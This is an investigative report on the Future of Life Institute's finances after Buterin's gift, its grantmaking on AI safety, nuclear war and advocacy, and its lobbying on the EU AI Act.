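The accounts don't list the organizations that received the $26.7 million. Some of it could have gone to FLI's affiliates, as in 2022 and 2023, in which case the growth in outside grants would be smaller than it looks. FLI's 2025 tax return should show who received the money, at least for American recipients.

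Lightcone paid FLI $45.2 million, almost as much as the $46.2 million FLI spent. FLI seems to draw what it needs for the year and keep little in reserve. Its five weeks of reserves would be alarming for a charity without a rich affiliate, but FLI's auditors raised no doubt about its ability to keep operating.

### Why hold the money this way?

FLI's stated reason for having an endowment is that it provides long-term stability and independence. FLF said on its first return that the $25 million would support its research and operations from 2023. Lightcone's stated purpose is to support FLF's mission, mainly by making grants. None of these statements explains why FLI put the endowment in a separate charity instead of keeping it.

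Tax law is a strong possible reason. The IRS treats a 501(c)(3) as a private foundation unless the organization can show that it is a public charity. Private foundations pay a 1.39% tax on investment income and must generally distribute about 5% of their investments each year. They also face penalty taxes on lobbying that are high enough to effectively ban it. FLI lobbies in Washington and Brussels, so becoming a private foundation would have severely restricted its advocacy.

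Most charities avoid private foundation status by passing a public support test. At least a third of their support over five years must come from the public, and an individual's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. One very large gift can make a charity fail the test because it raises total support much more than public support.

FLI's total support from 2017 to 2021 was about $681 million, so no more than $13.6 million of Buterin's gift would have counted as public support. All other contributions in those years came to $12.5 million. Even if all of that counted, FLI's public support would have been $26.2 million, or 3.8% of the total, far below a third and also below the 10% minimum in a more lenient version of the test. The IRS sometimes lets a charity leave an unusually large, unexpected gift out of the calculation, so FLI might have kept its status anyway.

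By 2024 FLI qualified as a public charity in a different way. It was a "supporting organization", a charity that counts as public because it supports another public charity, in this case FLF. Lightcone had the same status in 2022. For both, the law required that the same people control the supporting organization and the charity it supports, so the overlapping boards are part of the legal arrangement. On paper, FLI, which was founded in 2014, now exists to support FLF, which it paid to set up in 2022. In its 2024 return, FLI counted all $17.4 million of its spending as support for FLF, on the grounds that the two have the same mission.

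FLF could lose its own public charity status. On its 2022 return, only $500,718 of its support, exactly 2%, counted as public, because nearly all of its money came from one source. It didn't have to pass the public support test then, because new charities get five years to build up that support. FLF's five years end on 31 December 2026. The test covers a moving five-year period, so FLI's $25 million gift will soon drop out of the calculation, and FLF will need enough support from other sources. If it fails, FLI and Lightcone will have to find another charity to support or another way to qualify.

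The tax rules may have shaped this structure, an inference that closely fits the filings. After a $150.8 million loss in one year, the directors may also have wanted to keep long-term investments apart from the money that pays salaries. A separate charity also gives the endowment some protection if someone sues FLI over its campaigns. Neither FLI nor Lightcone gives these reasons in its filings.

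Privacy could be a third motive, but mainly for using the donor-advised funds. Lightcone and FLF publish their own tax returns, so anyone who knows their names can look up their assets and American grantees. A sponsor of donor-advised funds publishes one return covering all its accounts, and doesn't have to show who advised which grant or how much is in each account. Once money enters such a fund, outsiders can trace it only if the adviser or the recipient chooses to disclose the grant.

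FLI's public communications have made the money unnecessarily hard to follow. Its annual report for 2022 put income at about $10,000 and spending at $4.4 million, while its tax return for the same year shows $379.0 million of spending. The report covered "FLI activities" and left grants out of its spending table, but it didn't mention Lightcone or FLF. Someone who relied on it would have thought FLI still held an endowment of several hundred million dollars, when it had less than $12 million in its own name.

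### How much is left?

Nobody outside the group can give an exact figure, but the records put limits on it. The estimate below is for the end of 2025 and covers money from Buterin's gift, including investment gains, that FLI or its directors still control or advise on how to use.

| Where the money is | Last known amount | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | $4.3 million, end of 2025 | $4 million |
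| Lightcone Foundation | $174.4 million, end of 2024 | $110–145 million |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million, end of 2022 | $0–25 million |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $30.8 million paid in, 2021–2024 | $0–31 million |
| Unidentified grants of 2022 | $180.9 million, 2022 | $0–181 million |
| **Total** | | **$114–386 million** |

The estimate for Lightcone is the firmest. Subtracting its 2025 payment to FLI leaves $129 million. It gave about $13 million to recipients other than FLI in 2024. The low figure assumes $20 million of other grants in 2025 and no investment gains, and the high figure assumes $5 million of other grants and a 15% return.

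For the last three rows, the low figure applies if the group has spent everything, and the high figure applies if it has spent and earned nothing. The true total could be higher than $386 million if the donor-advised funds held shares through the strong markets of 2023 and 2024. It could be lower than $114 million only if Lightcone made much larger grants in 2025 than in 2024, or lost money.

A remaining total of around $300 million seems more likely than either extreme. Someone would have had to give away about $60 million a year for three years to use up the unidentified $181 million by the end of 2025. That yearly amount is more than FLI spent in 2025, and grants that large would be hard to miss. But the $300 million estimate assumes the unidentified money went to donor-advised funds. If it went to a recipient that FLI doesn't control or advise, at most about $205 million can remain.

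At its 2025 rate of spending, FLI could run for two and a half years on $114 million and for about six and a half on $300 million, not counting investment gains. Part of that time has already passed in 2026.

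## Who has received FLI's grants?

FLI has used Buterin's money to support PhD students, AI safety laboratories and simulations of nuclear winter. More recently it has also backed advocates, journalists and film-makers. It has published amounts for 27 grants to organizations from 2022 to 2024, which total $16.5 million. Three calls for proposals account for about $7 million more, and research fellowships for another few million.

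### How FLI gives money away

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't accept unsolicited funding requests. Its *Grantmaking work* page says funding is available through a published call for proposals, a contest, a fellowship, or a collaboration on one of FLI's own projects, such as a film about autonomous weapons.

FLI also makes "institutional grants" directly to organizations. Organizations can't request these grants uninvited, so FLI presumably approaches recipients itself or finds them through other funders. In 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI joined a round organized by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices attached to AI chips that could check or enforce rules about how people use the chips.

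Outside experts help make some of these decisions. For its 2022 call on the effects of nuclear war, FLI assembled a panel to screen short letters of intent, then invited some applicants to submit proposals of up to 15 pages. On its *Nuclear War Research* page, FLI promised confidential peer review by outside experts, similar to that of major American science funders. Reviewers were to rank projects by expected impact per dollar. Universities could add no more than 15% for overheads.

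For institutional grants, FLI publishes the purpose and usually the amount. Its grant pages don't mention any outside review of them.

### The $25 million programme of 2021

FLI announced its first grants from the windfall on 3 June 2021, less than three weeks after Buterin destroyed most of his SHIB. It promised $25 million over several years. In the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) thanked Buterin "and the Shiba Inu community".

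The programme aimed to reduce existential risks directly, prevent political upheavals that damage international cooperation, improve that cooperation, and develop hopeful visions of the long-term future. None of these aims was specific to AI. FLI planned to pursue them through "Shiba Inu Grants", mainly for research, and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which it thought might include summer programmes for high school students.

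FLI hasn't said which of its later grants count towards the $25 million, apart from those for nuclear research. The published institutional grants for 2022 to 2024 and the three calls with known budgets total $23.7 million, excluding fellowships, so FLI had probably committed the full amount by about the end of 2024. Its grants in 2025 alone came to more than that.

### The Buterin fellowships

The fellowships pay for research on what FLI calls AI existential safety. Fellows study how AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, or look for technical ways to make such a disaster much less likely. Work on preventing self-driving car crashes or removing bias from software that predicts reoffending qualifies only if it is part of a plan to address these existential risks.

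A PhD fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at a university in the United States, Britain or Canada, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page. *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, also from the institute, lists a stipend of $80,000 a year and the same $10,000 for research costs. Postdoctoral fellows need a mentor and can hold the award for up to three years, according to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

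| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **4** |

FLI announced three PhD fellows for 2023, but it now lists one of them, Yawen Duan, in the class of 2026. If every PhD fellow took the full five years and every postdoc took three, their stipends would cost about $4.4 million. Tuition would add more, perhaps millions.

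Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, all from the first class, co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Zhijing Jin, also from that class, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and has studied whether groups of AI agents can learn to cooperate.

FLI's fellows must agree to give half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any bonus or stock options, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. This covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The condition applies even to jobs on safety teams, because FLI considers such a move "a net negative for humanity".

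FLI says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. Its concern is reasonable, since people who expect to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. But the companies have the most advanced models and employ many of the people who study how to make them safe. A student who thinks safety work is most useful at these companies must either turn down the fellowship or accept a heavy financial penalty. The condition makes a grant for technical research depend partly on agreeing with FLI's politics.

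FLI won't take applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction, and it has given no date for resuming. The pause also affects a separate PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance, which FLI launched in 2024.

### Nuclear war

FLI's largest public research programme outside AI is on the consequences of nuclear war. In 2022, FLI offered at least $3 million for this research, with typical awards of $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. It later funded ten projects.

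Together, the projects cover most of the steps by which a nuclear war could cause a global famine. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years, lowering temperatures and causing harvests to fail. One team is writing open-source software to compile lists of likely targets and war scenarios. Another is simulating how a whole city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Others study crops, the ozone layer, and the damage that extra ultraviolet light would do to plants and plankton.

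One of the funded teams had already estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. That work used only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. FLI's grant lets the team repeat it with several models and account for farmers switching crops, among other things.

FLI set up this programme with a message in mind. It had just given an award to the scientists who discovered nuclear winter, and Akhil (2022), in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter*, called for science and advocacy that could "compel policymakers" to reduce the risk. Still, some of the projects could undermine the alarming estimates. One uses a more detailed British climate model to check the results of simpler, coarser models. Researchers on a crop-modelling project, however, expect to find that earlier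 work was too optimistic, because crop models mostly deal with heat and drought and handle frost and waterlogged soil badly.

### Smaller calls and contests on AI

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, worth $240,000 in all. Ten funded papers on how AI might affect poverty, health (including maternal mortality), energy and climate change. That call drew over 100 submissions, most from the Global South. The other six funded designs for international institutions to govern advanced AI, including a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and a global agency for human-level AI.

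FLI's *New $4 million grants program!* newsletter announced a much larger call that year, about AI concentrating power in a few hands. Northwestern University's *How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration* describes the call's aim as a world of "meaningful human agency", in which people redesign institutions and incentives as well as the technology. FLI funded 13 projects, so the average grant was at most about $308,000.

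For its next call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, FLI wanted people who could reach the public. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, applicants had until 4 February 2025 to send three 200-word statements on the project, its likely impact and their track record. FLI planned to tell them within three weeks whether to submit a full proposal. Anyone at a university or non-profit could apply, and others could apply through a charity that would handle the money for them.

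FLI has also funded religious groups. One of its 2025 institutional grants supports Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed project in Utah that brings people together to discuss what AI means for different beliefs and practices.

Contests are FLI's cheapest programmes. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest offered $100,000 in prizes for plausible, hopeful accounts of life in 2045 with powerful AI and no major wars. It drew 144 entries from 44 countries. In 2024 FLI gave out $70,000 for works that explain the dangers of superintelligence to the public. The top prize of $20,000 went to Suzy Shepherd for *Writing Doom*, a short film set in the writers' room of a television series.

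### How the mix has changed

The table sorts the institutional grants listed on FLI's yearly pages by main purpose. "Policy" includes training people for policy careers, and "advocacy" includes building coalitions and reaching out to particular communities.

| Main purpose | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI research | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy research and training | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
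| Advocacy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Media and visions of the future | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Other or general risks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **16** | **6** | **8** |

The early grants were the most varied. In 2022 FLI gave $1 million to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which works on volcanoes and climate change as well as AI. According to FLI's *2022 Grants* page, its support paid for a five-year post for the centre's new director, Matthew Connelly. FLI also gave $170,000 to a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, partly to teach them about nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI.

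FLI moved firmly into funding technical research in 2023. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants worth $8.6 million, with 54% of the money going to technical groups. The largest grant, $1.86 million, went to FAR AI, which takes on safety projects too big for universities and not profitable enough for companies. The Alignment Research Center received $1.4 million for a team that was learning to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The team is now METR, an independent evaluator.

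None of the six institutional grants FLI highlighted for 2024, or the eight for 2025, mainly funds technical AI research. FLI's *2025 Grants* page lists grants for a reporting project, "Unmasking AI", and for film and television work by HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company. FLI also funded a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and parenting, and a fellowship that helps people start AI policy careers in Europe.

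This exaggerates the change somewhat, because FLI still had technical fellows, its 2024 chip-hardware round was technical, and each yearly page covers only some of its grants. The gap in the record is very large for 2025. Only one of the eight grants on that year's page has a published amount, $485,000 for the Foresight Institute's work on hopeful futures (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026), so the eight could account for most of that year's $26.7 million or very little of it.

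FLI's own totals also don't show who paid for the grants it lists. Its 2023 report lists $8.6 million of grants and puts spending on grantmaking at $9.9 million, but the second figure includes the $6.5 million that FLI sent to Lightcone. Its tax return suggests that FLI itself paid at most about $2.7 million of the listed grants. Donor-advised funds probably paid the rest, as they did for some of the 2022 grants.

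Even so, it is fairly clear that FLI's grants are shifting toward changing laws and public opinion. FLI now believes that safety researchers do harm by joining the leading AI companies, which gives it good reason to make this shift. Its grantmaking page still states that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research, although FLI has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

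### Paying advocates and lobbying

Several of FLI's grantees try to influence AI policy themselves:

| Recipient | Published amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,850,000 (2024) | General support |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,500,000 (2024) | AI's effects on nuclear, biological, military and cyber risks |
| Center for Humane Technology | $500,000 (2023) | AI policy work and coordinated messaging |
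| The Future Society | $365,000 (2023) | General support |
| The Elders | $294,160 (2024) | A project on long-term leadership |
| Encode | $250,000 (2024) | General support |

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which wants guarantees that AI systems will operate safely, received general support again in 2025. The Future Society also received general support in 2021.

None of this necessarily counts as lobbying by FLI. Under US tax law, a grant counts towards the giver's lobbying limit if the giver earmarks it for lobbying. General support doesn't count, even if the recipient later spends some of it on a campaign for a bill. That spending counts towards the recipient's own limit.

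A funder can therefore support more lobbying than it could legally do itself. Ten independent charities that each spend $1 million a year could spend up to $175,000 each on lobbying, or $1.75 million together, while FLI itself could spend at most $1 million. There's little reason to think FLI makes grants to get around its limit, because it has never come close to reaching it.

The Federation of American Scientists, founded by scientists in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, is using its grant mostly for research. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the federation described an 18-month project to bring security and technology experts together and inform policy.

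Encode, which organizes young people to press for AI rules, does work that is closer to FLI's own campaigns. In 2024, FLI gave Encode $250,000 and worked with it on a campaign to ban deepfakes. FLI credits that campaign with helping the push for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, also joined FLI in an open letter and received FLI money for related work.

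Grants to journalists raise a different problem because FLI itself lobbies on AI policy. It gave $150,000 to Tarbell, which pays reporters to investigate harms from AI, including the lobbying that shapes AI policy. Readers therefore have reason to want to know who paid for a story. FLI states that it has no editorial control over the reporting for "Unmasking AI". That should protect individual articles, but FLI still chooses which kinds of investigation to pay for.

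### The Improve the News Foundation

Tegmark founded Improve the News, a project that compares how different outlets cover the same events. Its foundation was one of three grant recipients that FLI highlighted for 2021. FLI's *2021 Grants* page describes a vision of "less hate and more understanding" and lists the grant as general support. It doesn't give the amount or mention Tegmark's connection.

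FLI could have given Improve the News at most about $3.4 million in 2021, because the other $10 million of its grants that year went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Kindora lists several FLI grants to Improve the News in a single year, but its dates are unreliable, so the grants may have been made in successive years. Lightcone gave Improve the News and the Beneficial AI Foundation a combined total of nearly $10 million in 2023 and 2024. Improve the News has therefore probably received several million dollars from FLI and Lightcone together.

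A US public charity may fund another charity that one of its directors founded. The usual safeguard is for that director to disclose the connection and stay out of the decision. This is awkward for FLI because Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married and hold two of its five board seats. If both stepped aside, three directors would be left to decide, while only two would have been left on Lightcone's four-person board in 2022. FLI doesn't say on its page about the grant whether either of them stepped aside.

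The grant fits what FLI had promised. Its 2021 programme aimed to prevent political upheaval, and Buterin has said the roadmap FLI showed him included helping people find out what is true. In its 2022 call for nuclear research, FLI listed "new pro-social platforms" among its priorities, alongside AI, nuclear war and biological risks.

That list also included preserving biodiversity, the field of Wise Ancestors, another of the three groups FLI highlighted for 2021. Aguirre sits on Wise Ancestors' board. So at least two of the three recipients have ties to FLI's directors, and those two groups work on the two more surprising priorities on FLI's list. The directors may simply have founded or joined organizations in fields they already cared about. But without an open call, other groups couldn't compete for the money, and outsiders can't tell whether an equally good project with no ties to the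 directors would have received it.

### The offer to a far-right newspaper's foundation

On 13 January 2023, Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Expo called FLI "Elon Musk-funded" in its headline, and Vice called it "Elon Musk-Backed" a few days later. Buterin's gift to FLI was much larger than Musk's but was still little known.

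FLI replied on 18 January with a post titled "Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal". Tegmark said FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during background checks a few months after the initial offer, and had immediately revoked the grant.

On this account, FLI's checks worked but came too late. "Rejected" is also a generous word, since FLI offered the money and then withdrew the offer. Nya Dagbladet publishes openly online, so some basic research beforehand would probably have prevented the offer. In FLI's nuclear-war grant call at about the same time, applicants had to pass two rounds of review before receiving an award.

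FLI now commits on its grantmaking page not to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. That rule wouldn't necessarily exclude a newspaper with extreme politics, so FLI still relies on vetting applicants before it makes an offer.

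## What did FLI lobby for in Brussels, and what did it get?

FLI mainly lobbied in Brussels to make the companies that develop general-purpose AI legally responsible for its safety. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does that. FLI also wanted outside inspections of these models before they go on sale, but didn't get them. ChatGPT probably did more than FLI to get developers' duties into the law.

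### The gap in the first draft

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour or personal data. It classed some other uses as high-risk in eight areas, including education, policing and critical infrastructure. Before going on sale, a high-risk system needed a "conformity assessment", a check that it met the law's requirements. Most other AI faced few rules or none.

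The draft left out AI with no single intended use, such as a language model that can write advertisements, answer patients' questions and screen job applicants. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes showing that the Commission had seen no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated". A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to make the whole product comply, while the model's developer would have had no obligations.

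FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as debate on the draft was starting. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, had joined that May as its director of European policy, and the team had three people, according to NEWS.am's retelling of a November 2022 Politico profile. FLI published its first position paper on the Act on 4 August 2021. In it, FLI asked legislators to account for AI's full and future risks, protect fundamental rights better and support European innovation, according to a literature note on the paper.

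### Why regulate the developer?

FLI made its case most fully in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Several hundred products may depend on one language model, so they can all inherit its flaws. Researchers had found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, associated Muslims with violence. That bias could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and the small companies selling these products might discover it only after building them. The model's developer chose the training data and the design, so it is in a better position to find and fix the problem.

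FLI also took a commercial argument from ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI. It argued that if customers carried all the duties, small European companies would pay for compliance work that might be technically impossible, while the large American and Chinese developers would pay nothing.

FLI gave legislators draft text for three articles. Developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, as far as possible, its other requirements for high-risk systems. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information and keep checking for new risks. An accredited outside body would assess each system before sale. A company that adapted the system for a high-risk use would take on duties of its own.

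Google and Microsoft objected that nobody can manage a product's risks without knowing its purpose. Google told the Commission that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". This objection has some merit, since no developer can foresee every use of a general model, and most uses are harmless. FLI replied that product safety law already requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable uses. Some defects, such as bias or a tendency to reveal personal data, are also present before a customer chooses a use for the model.

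### The Council accepts the principle

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a presidency that changes every six months. Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, but it mostly exempted these systems until someone gave them a use that the Act covered. In May 2022 France proposed real requirements for developers, lighter than those for high-risk systems. Developers would check their own compliance, whereas FLI wanted an outside body to do it. Some governments welcomed France's proposal, and others wanted no rules for general-purpose AI.

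Opposition to the proposals grew that autumn. BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft created, urged the EU to reject them, and the US government sent the Council a paper calling such duties "very burdensome". On 25 October FLI published an open letter in which ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organizations EDRi and Access Now, asked that developers and users share responsibility according to their control and resources (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)).

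The Council agreed its text in December 2022. It accepted that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details at least a year and a half later. It also exempted developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. FLI thought this exemption would let a rich company escape its duties by adding a line to its instructions.

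### Parliament after ChatGPT

The European Parliament seemed likely to put the question off too, since its members (MEPs) were split. The Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with an undetermined use as high-risk, while the conservative ECR group wanted to leave general-purpose systems out unless someone gave them a specific regulated use.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By March, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs leading work on the Act, were proposing to class systems like it as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, replied that this would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". MEPs recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, the most in any month covered by Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, had also published Schyns's report.

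Parliament settled on a compromise in June 2023. General-purpose AI would not automatically count as high-risk, but developers of "foundation models", on which others build products, would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that AI had made the content and summarize their use of copyrighted training data.

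FLI welcomed these duties and asked for more. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted the duties to apply to all general-purpose systems, including future ones that could plan and carry out actions. They again asked for outside assessment and an end to the Council's exemption. They wanted developers to run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to find out how companies were using their models and cut off dangerous uses. They also wanted a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement.

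The companies fought hardest against outside checks. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. The US government suggested that the experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses.

### France, Germany and Italy

In October 2023, negotiators were considering a special tier for the most capable models, with regular outside audits. France, Germany and Italy then opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

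France had high hopes for Mistral, a start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. FLI had argued that placing duties on developers would protect small European businesses from large foreign companies. This was one of its best arguments, but Mistral and Aleph Alpha weakened it because the duties would also fall on them.

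Brakel and Uuk had tried to answer this in July. They argued that Europe's place in AI would depend on investment, data and talent, and pointed to commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% in a decade under heavy regulation while traffic kept growing. The comparison is loose, since aviation was already a mature industry and Mistral was a few months old.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8–9 December, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Developers must generally document their models, inform the companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that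 any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk.

| What FLI asked for | What the final Act does |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Yes, with heavier duties for the most powerful models |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | No, developers evaluate their own models |
| "Know your customer" checks | No |
| No exemption for ruling out high-risk uses | Yes, the duties on models apply anyway |
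| A new EU agency for AI | Partly, through an AI Office inside the Commission |
| A ban on manipulation that goes beyond "subliminal" methods | Mostly, but it doesn't cover harm to society at large |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Power for the Commission to add high-risk uses outside the listed areas | No |

The last three requests come from FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). On manipulation, FLI argued that a ban limited to intentional harm would be meaningless, because companies rarely set out to harm people. The final ban covers systems whose purpose or effect is to distort behaviour.

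It is less clear how much the systemic-risk tier will achieve. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that "systemic risk" works more as a label for uncertainty about these models than as a firm threshold for action. FLI got its category into law, but the Commission has a good deal of freedom to decide what it means.

### How FLI lobbied, and what it spent

FLI wrote much of its advice as legal text, often in a column beside the Commission's own wording, so that an MEP's office could easily turn it into an amendment. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers do the drafting. Meta did the same on a larger scale, sending governments a 134-page document with its own versions of dozens of articles.

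FLI also made itself useful to people who had no interest in its politics. In *The AI Act*, Uuk (2021) invited readers to subscribe to a newsletter on the law, which still comes out every two weeks. FLI also runs a popular reference website about the Act, which carries FLI's name and has the full text, guides for small businesses and a tool that helps companies work out which rules apply to them.

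FLI did less well at getting meetings with MEPs. By mid-January 2023 MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 different lobbyists, including 28 with Google, 18 with the European consumer organization BEUC and 14 with Microsoft. FLI wasn't among the top ten, so it had nine at most. The true number could be higher, because most MEPs didn't have to report their meetings and their assistants never had to.

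FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, according to its entry in the EU Transparency Register, as quoted by Longterm Wiki. The figure, which FLI disclosed voluntarily, includes salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy.

| Who | Period | Declared EU lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2024 | €0.45 million |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together | 2025 | More than €35 million |
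| The 173 largest business lobbyists | 2026 ranking | €381.75 million a year |

The figure for the five companies comes from SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, and the business total comes from LobbyControl (2026). The five companies spent an average of about €7 million each, nearly 16 times as much as FLI. They lobby on many laws besides the AI Act, so the gap on AI alone was probably smaller.

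FLI's register entry lists six people working on EU policy, equivalent to 3.25 full-time jobs, so its Brussels operation has hardly grown since 2022. The sum it declared is less than a third of the $1.57 million listed for European policy work on its 2024 US tax return. Some of the rest may have gone to work outside the EU institutions, such as its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

FLI's declared funding has come from Buterin's money. Its entry in the EU register listed his gift in 2023, and its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register for 2025 listed the Lightcone Foundation. FLI declared no lobbying spending in Germany that year, although its German entry names three lobbyists and mentions direct meetings with members of the Bundestag. FLI says it refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any AI company. This makes it independent of the companies it wants to regulate,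 though not of its own affiliate.

### Was FLI decisive?

FLI had a good reputation in Brussels before ChatGPT existed. Politico's 2022 profile found that most people thought it had been effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Voss, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, but found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". His praise is somewhat more credible because Voss opposed the strictest proposals.

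The timing is also consistent with FLI having had some influence. FLI published its draft articles in March 2022, and France proposed duties for developers two months later. But FLI was not the only advocate. It credited Voss with suggesting a version of its definition of general-purpose AI, and its main economic argument came from ALLAI. Mozilla Foundation joined the same debate with *How the EU can take on general purpose AI in the AI Act*. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* describes a brief against exempting general-purpose AI that more than 50 institutions and individuals backed in April 2023. The brief's lead authors included Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired after she wrote about the harms of large language models.

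Before ChatGPT, this pressure had produced only a promise of later rules. In February 2023, Schyns still thought it "highly unlikely" that the final negotiations would produce strict duties for general-purpose AI, but ten months later they produced binding duties.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the Act, attributes the change to ChatGPT. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that ChatGPT arrived a week before the Council was due to finish its text and created "enormous time pressure". The article also lists FLI's 2023 pause letter among the causes of alarm. Mazzini now regrets much of the law, which gives him a reason to blame a sudden panic, but the dates support his account.

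Corporate Europe Observatory's two detailed accounts of the fight over general-purpose AI don't mention FLI, but they cover industry lobbying, so the omission is only weak evidence against FLI's importance. Stronger evidence is that FLI won mainly where many others wanted the same thing, and lost on customer checks and outside assessment before sale, where it asked for more than Parliament did.

The EU would probably have regulated these models without FLI once hundreds of millions of people were using them, but FLI helped get the subject into the negotiations early. When ChatGPT arrived, legislators already had definitions and draft articles to work from, and they had very little time to write new ones.

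### Did FLI distract from present harms?

Some people in Brussels worried that FLI's concern with unlikely disasters would draw attention from more pressing problems. Corporate Europe Observatory went further in 2023 and argued that talk of existential risk suited the large technology companies. It said such talk helped them get meetings with political leaders and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future while their products did harm now. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies "flood the zone" with possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies spread doubt about the dangers of smoking.

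FLI responds that the same failures cause both present and future harms. Brakel told Politico that planes had crashed because pilots couldn't overrule an autopilot, and that such harms might get worse as AI became more powerful. In its papers on the Act, FLI bases its arguments mostly on current problems, including discrimination, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It worked with rights groups on its open letter. The duties it wanted the Act to place on developers would help with biased hiring tools as well as future catastrophes.

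The critics have a better case about attention in the last months of negotiation. While foundation models dominated the debate, negotiators agreed in principle to let companies decide whether some of their own systems were high-risk. More than a hundred civil society groups called this a dangerous loophole. Brakel and Uuk also saw a conflict of interest in an earlier version, but they asked for strong central enforcement if the provision stayed in, and did not list its removal among their main recommendations.

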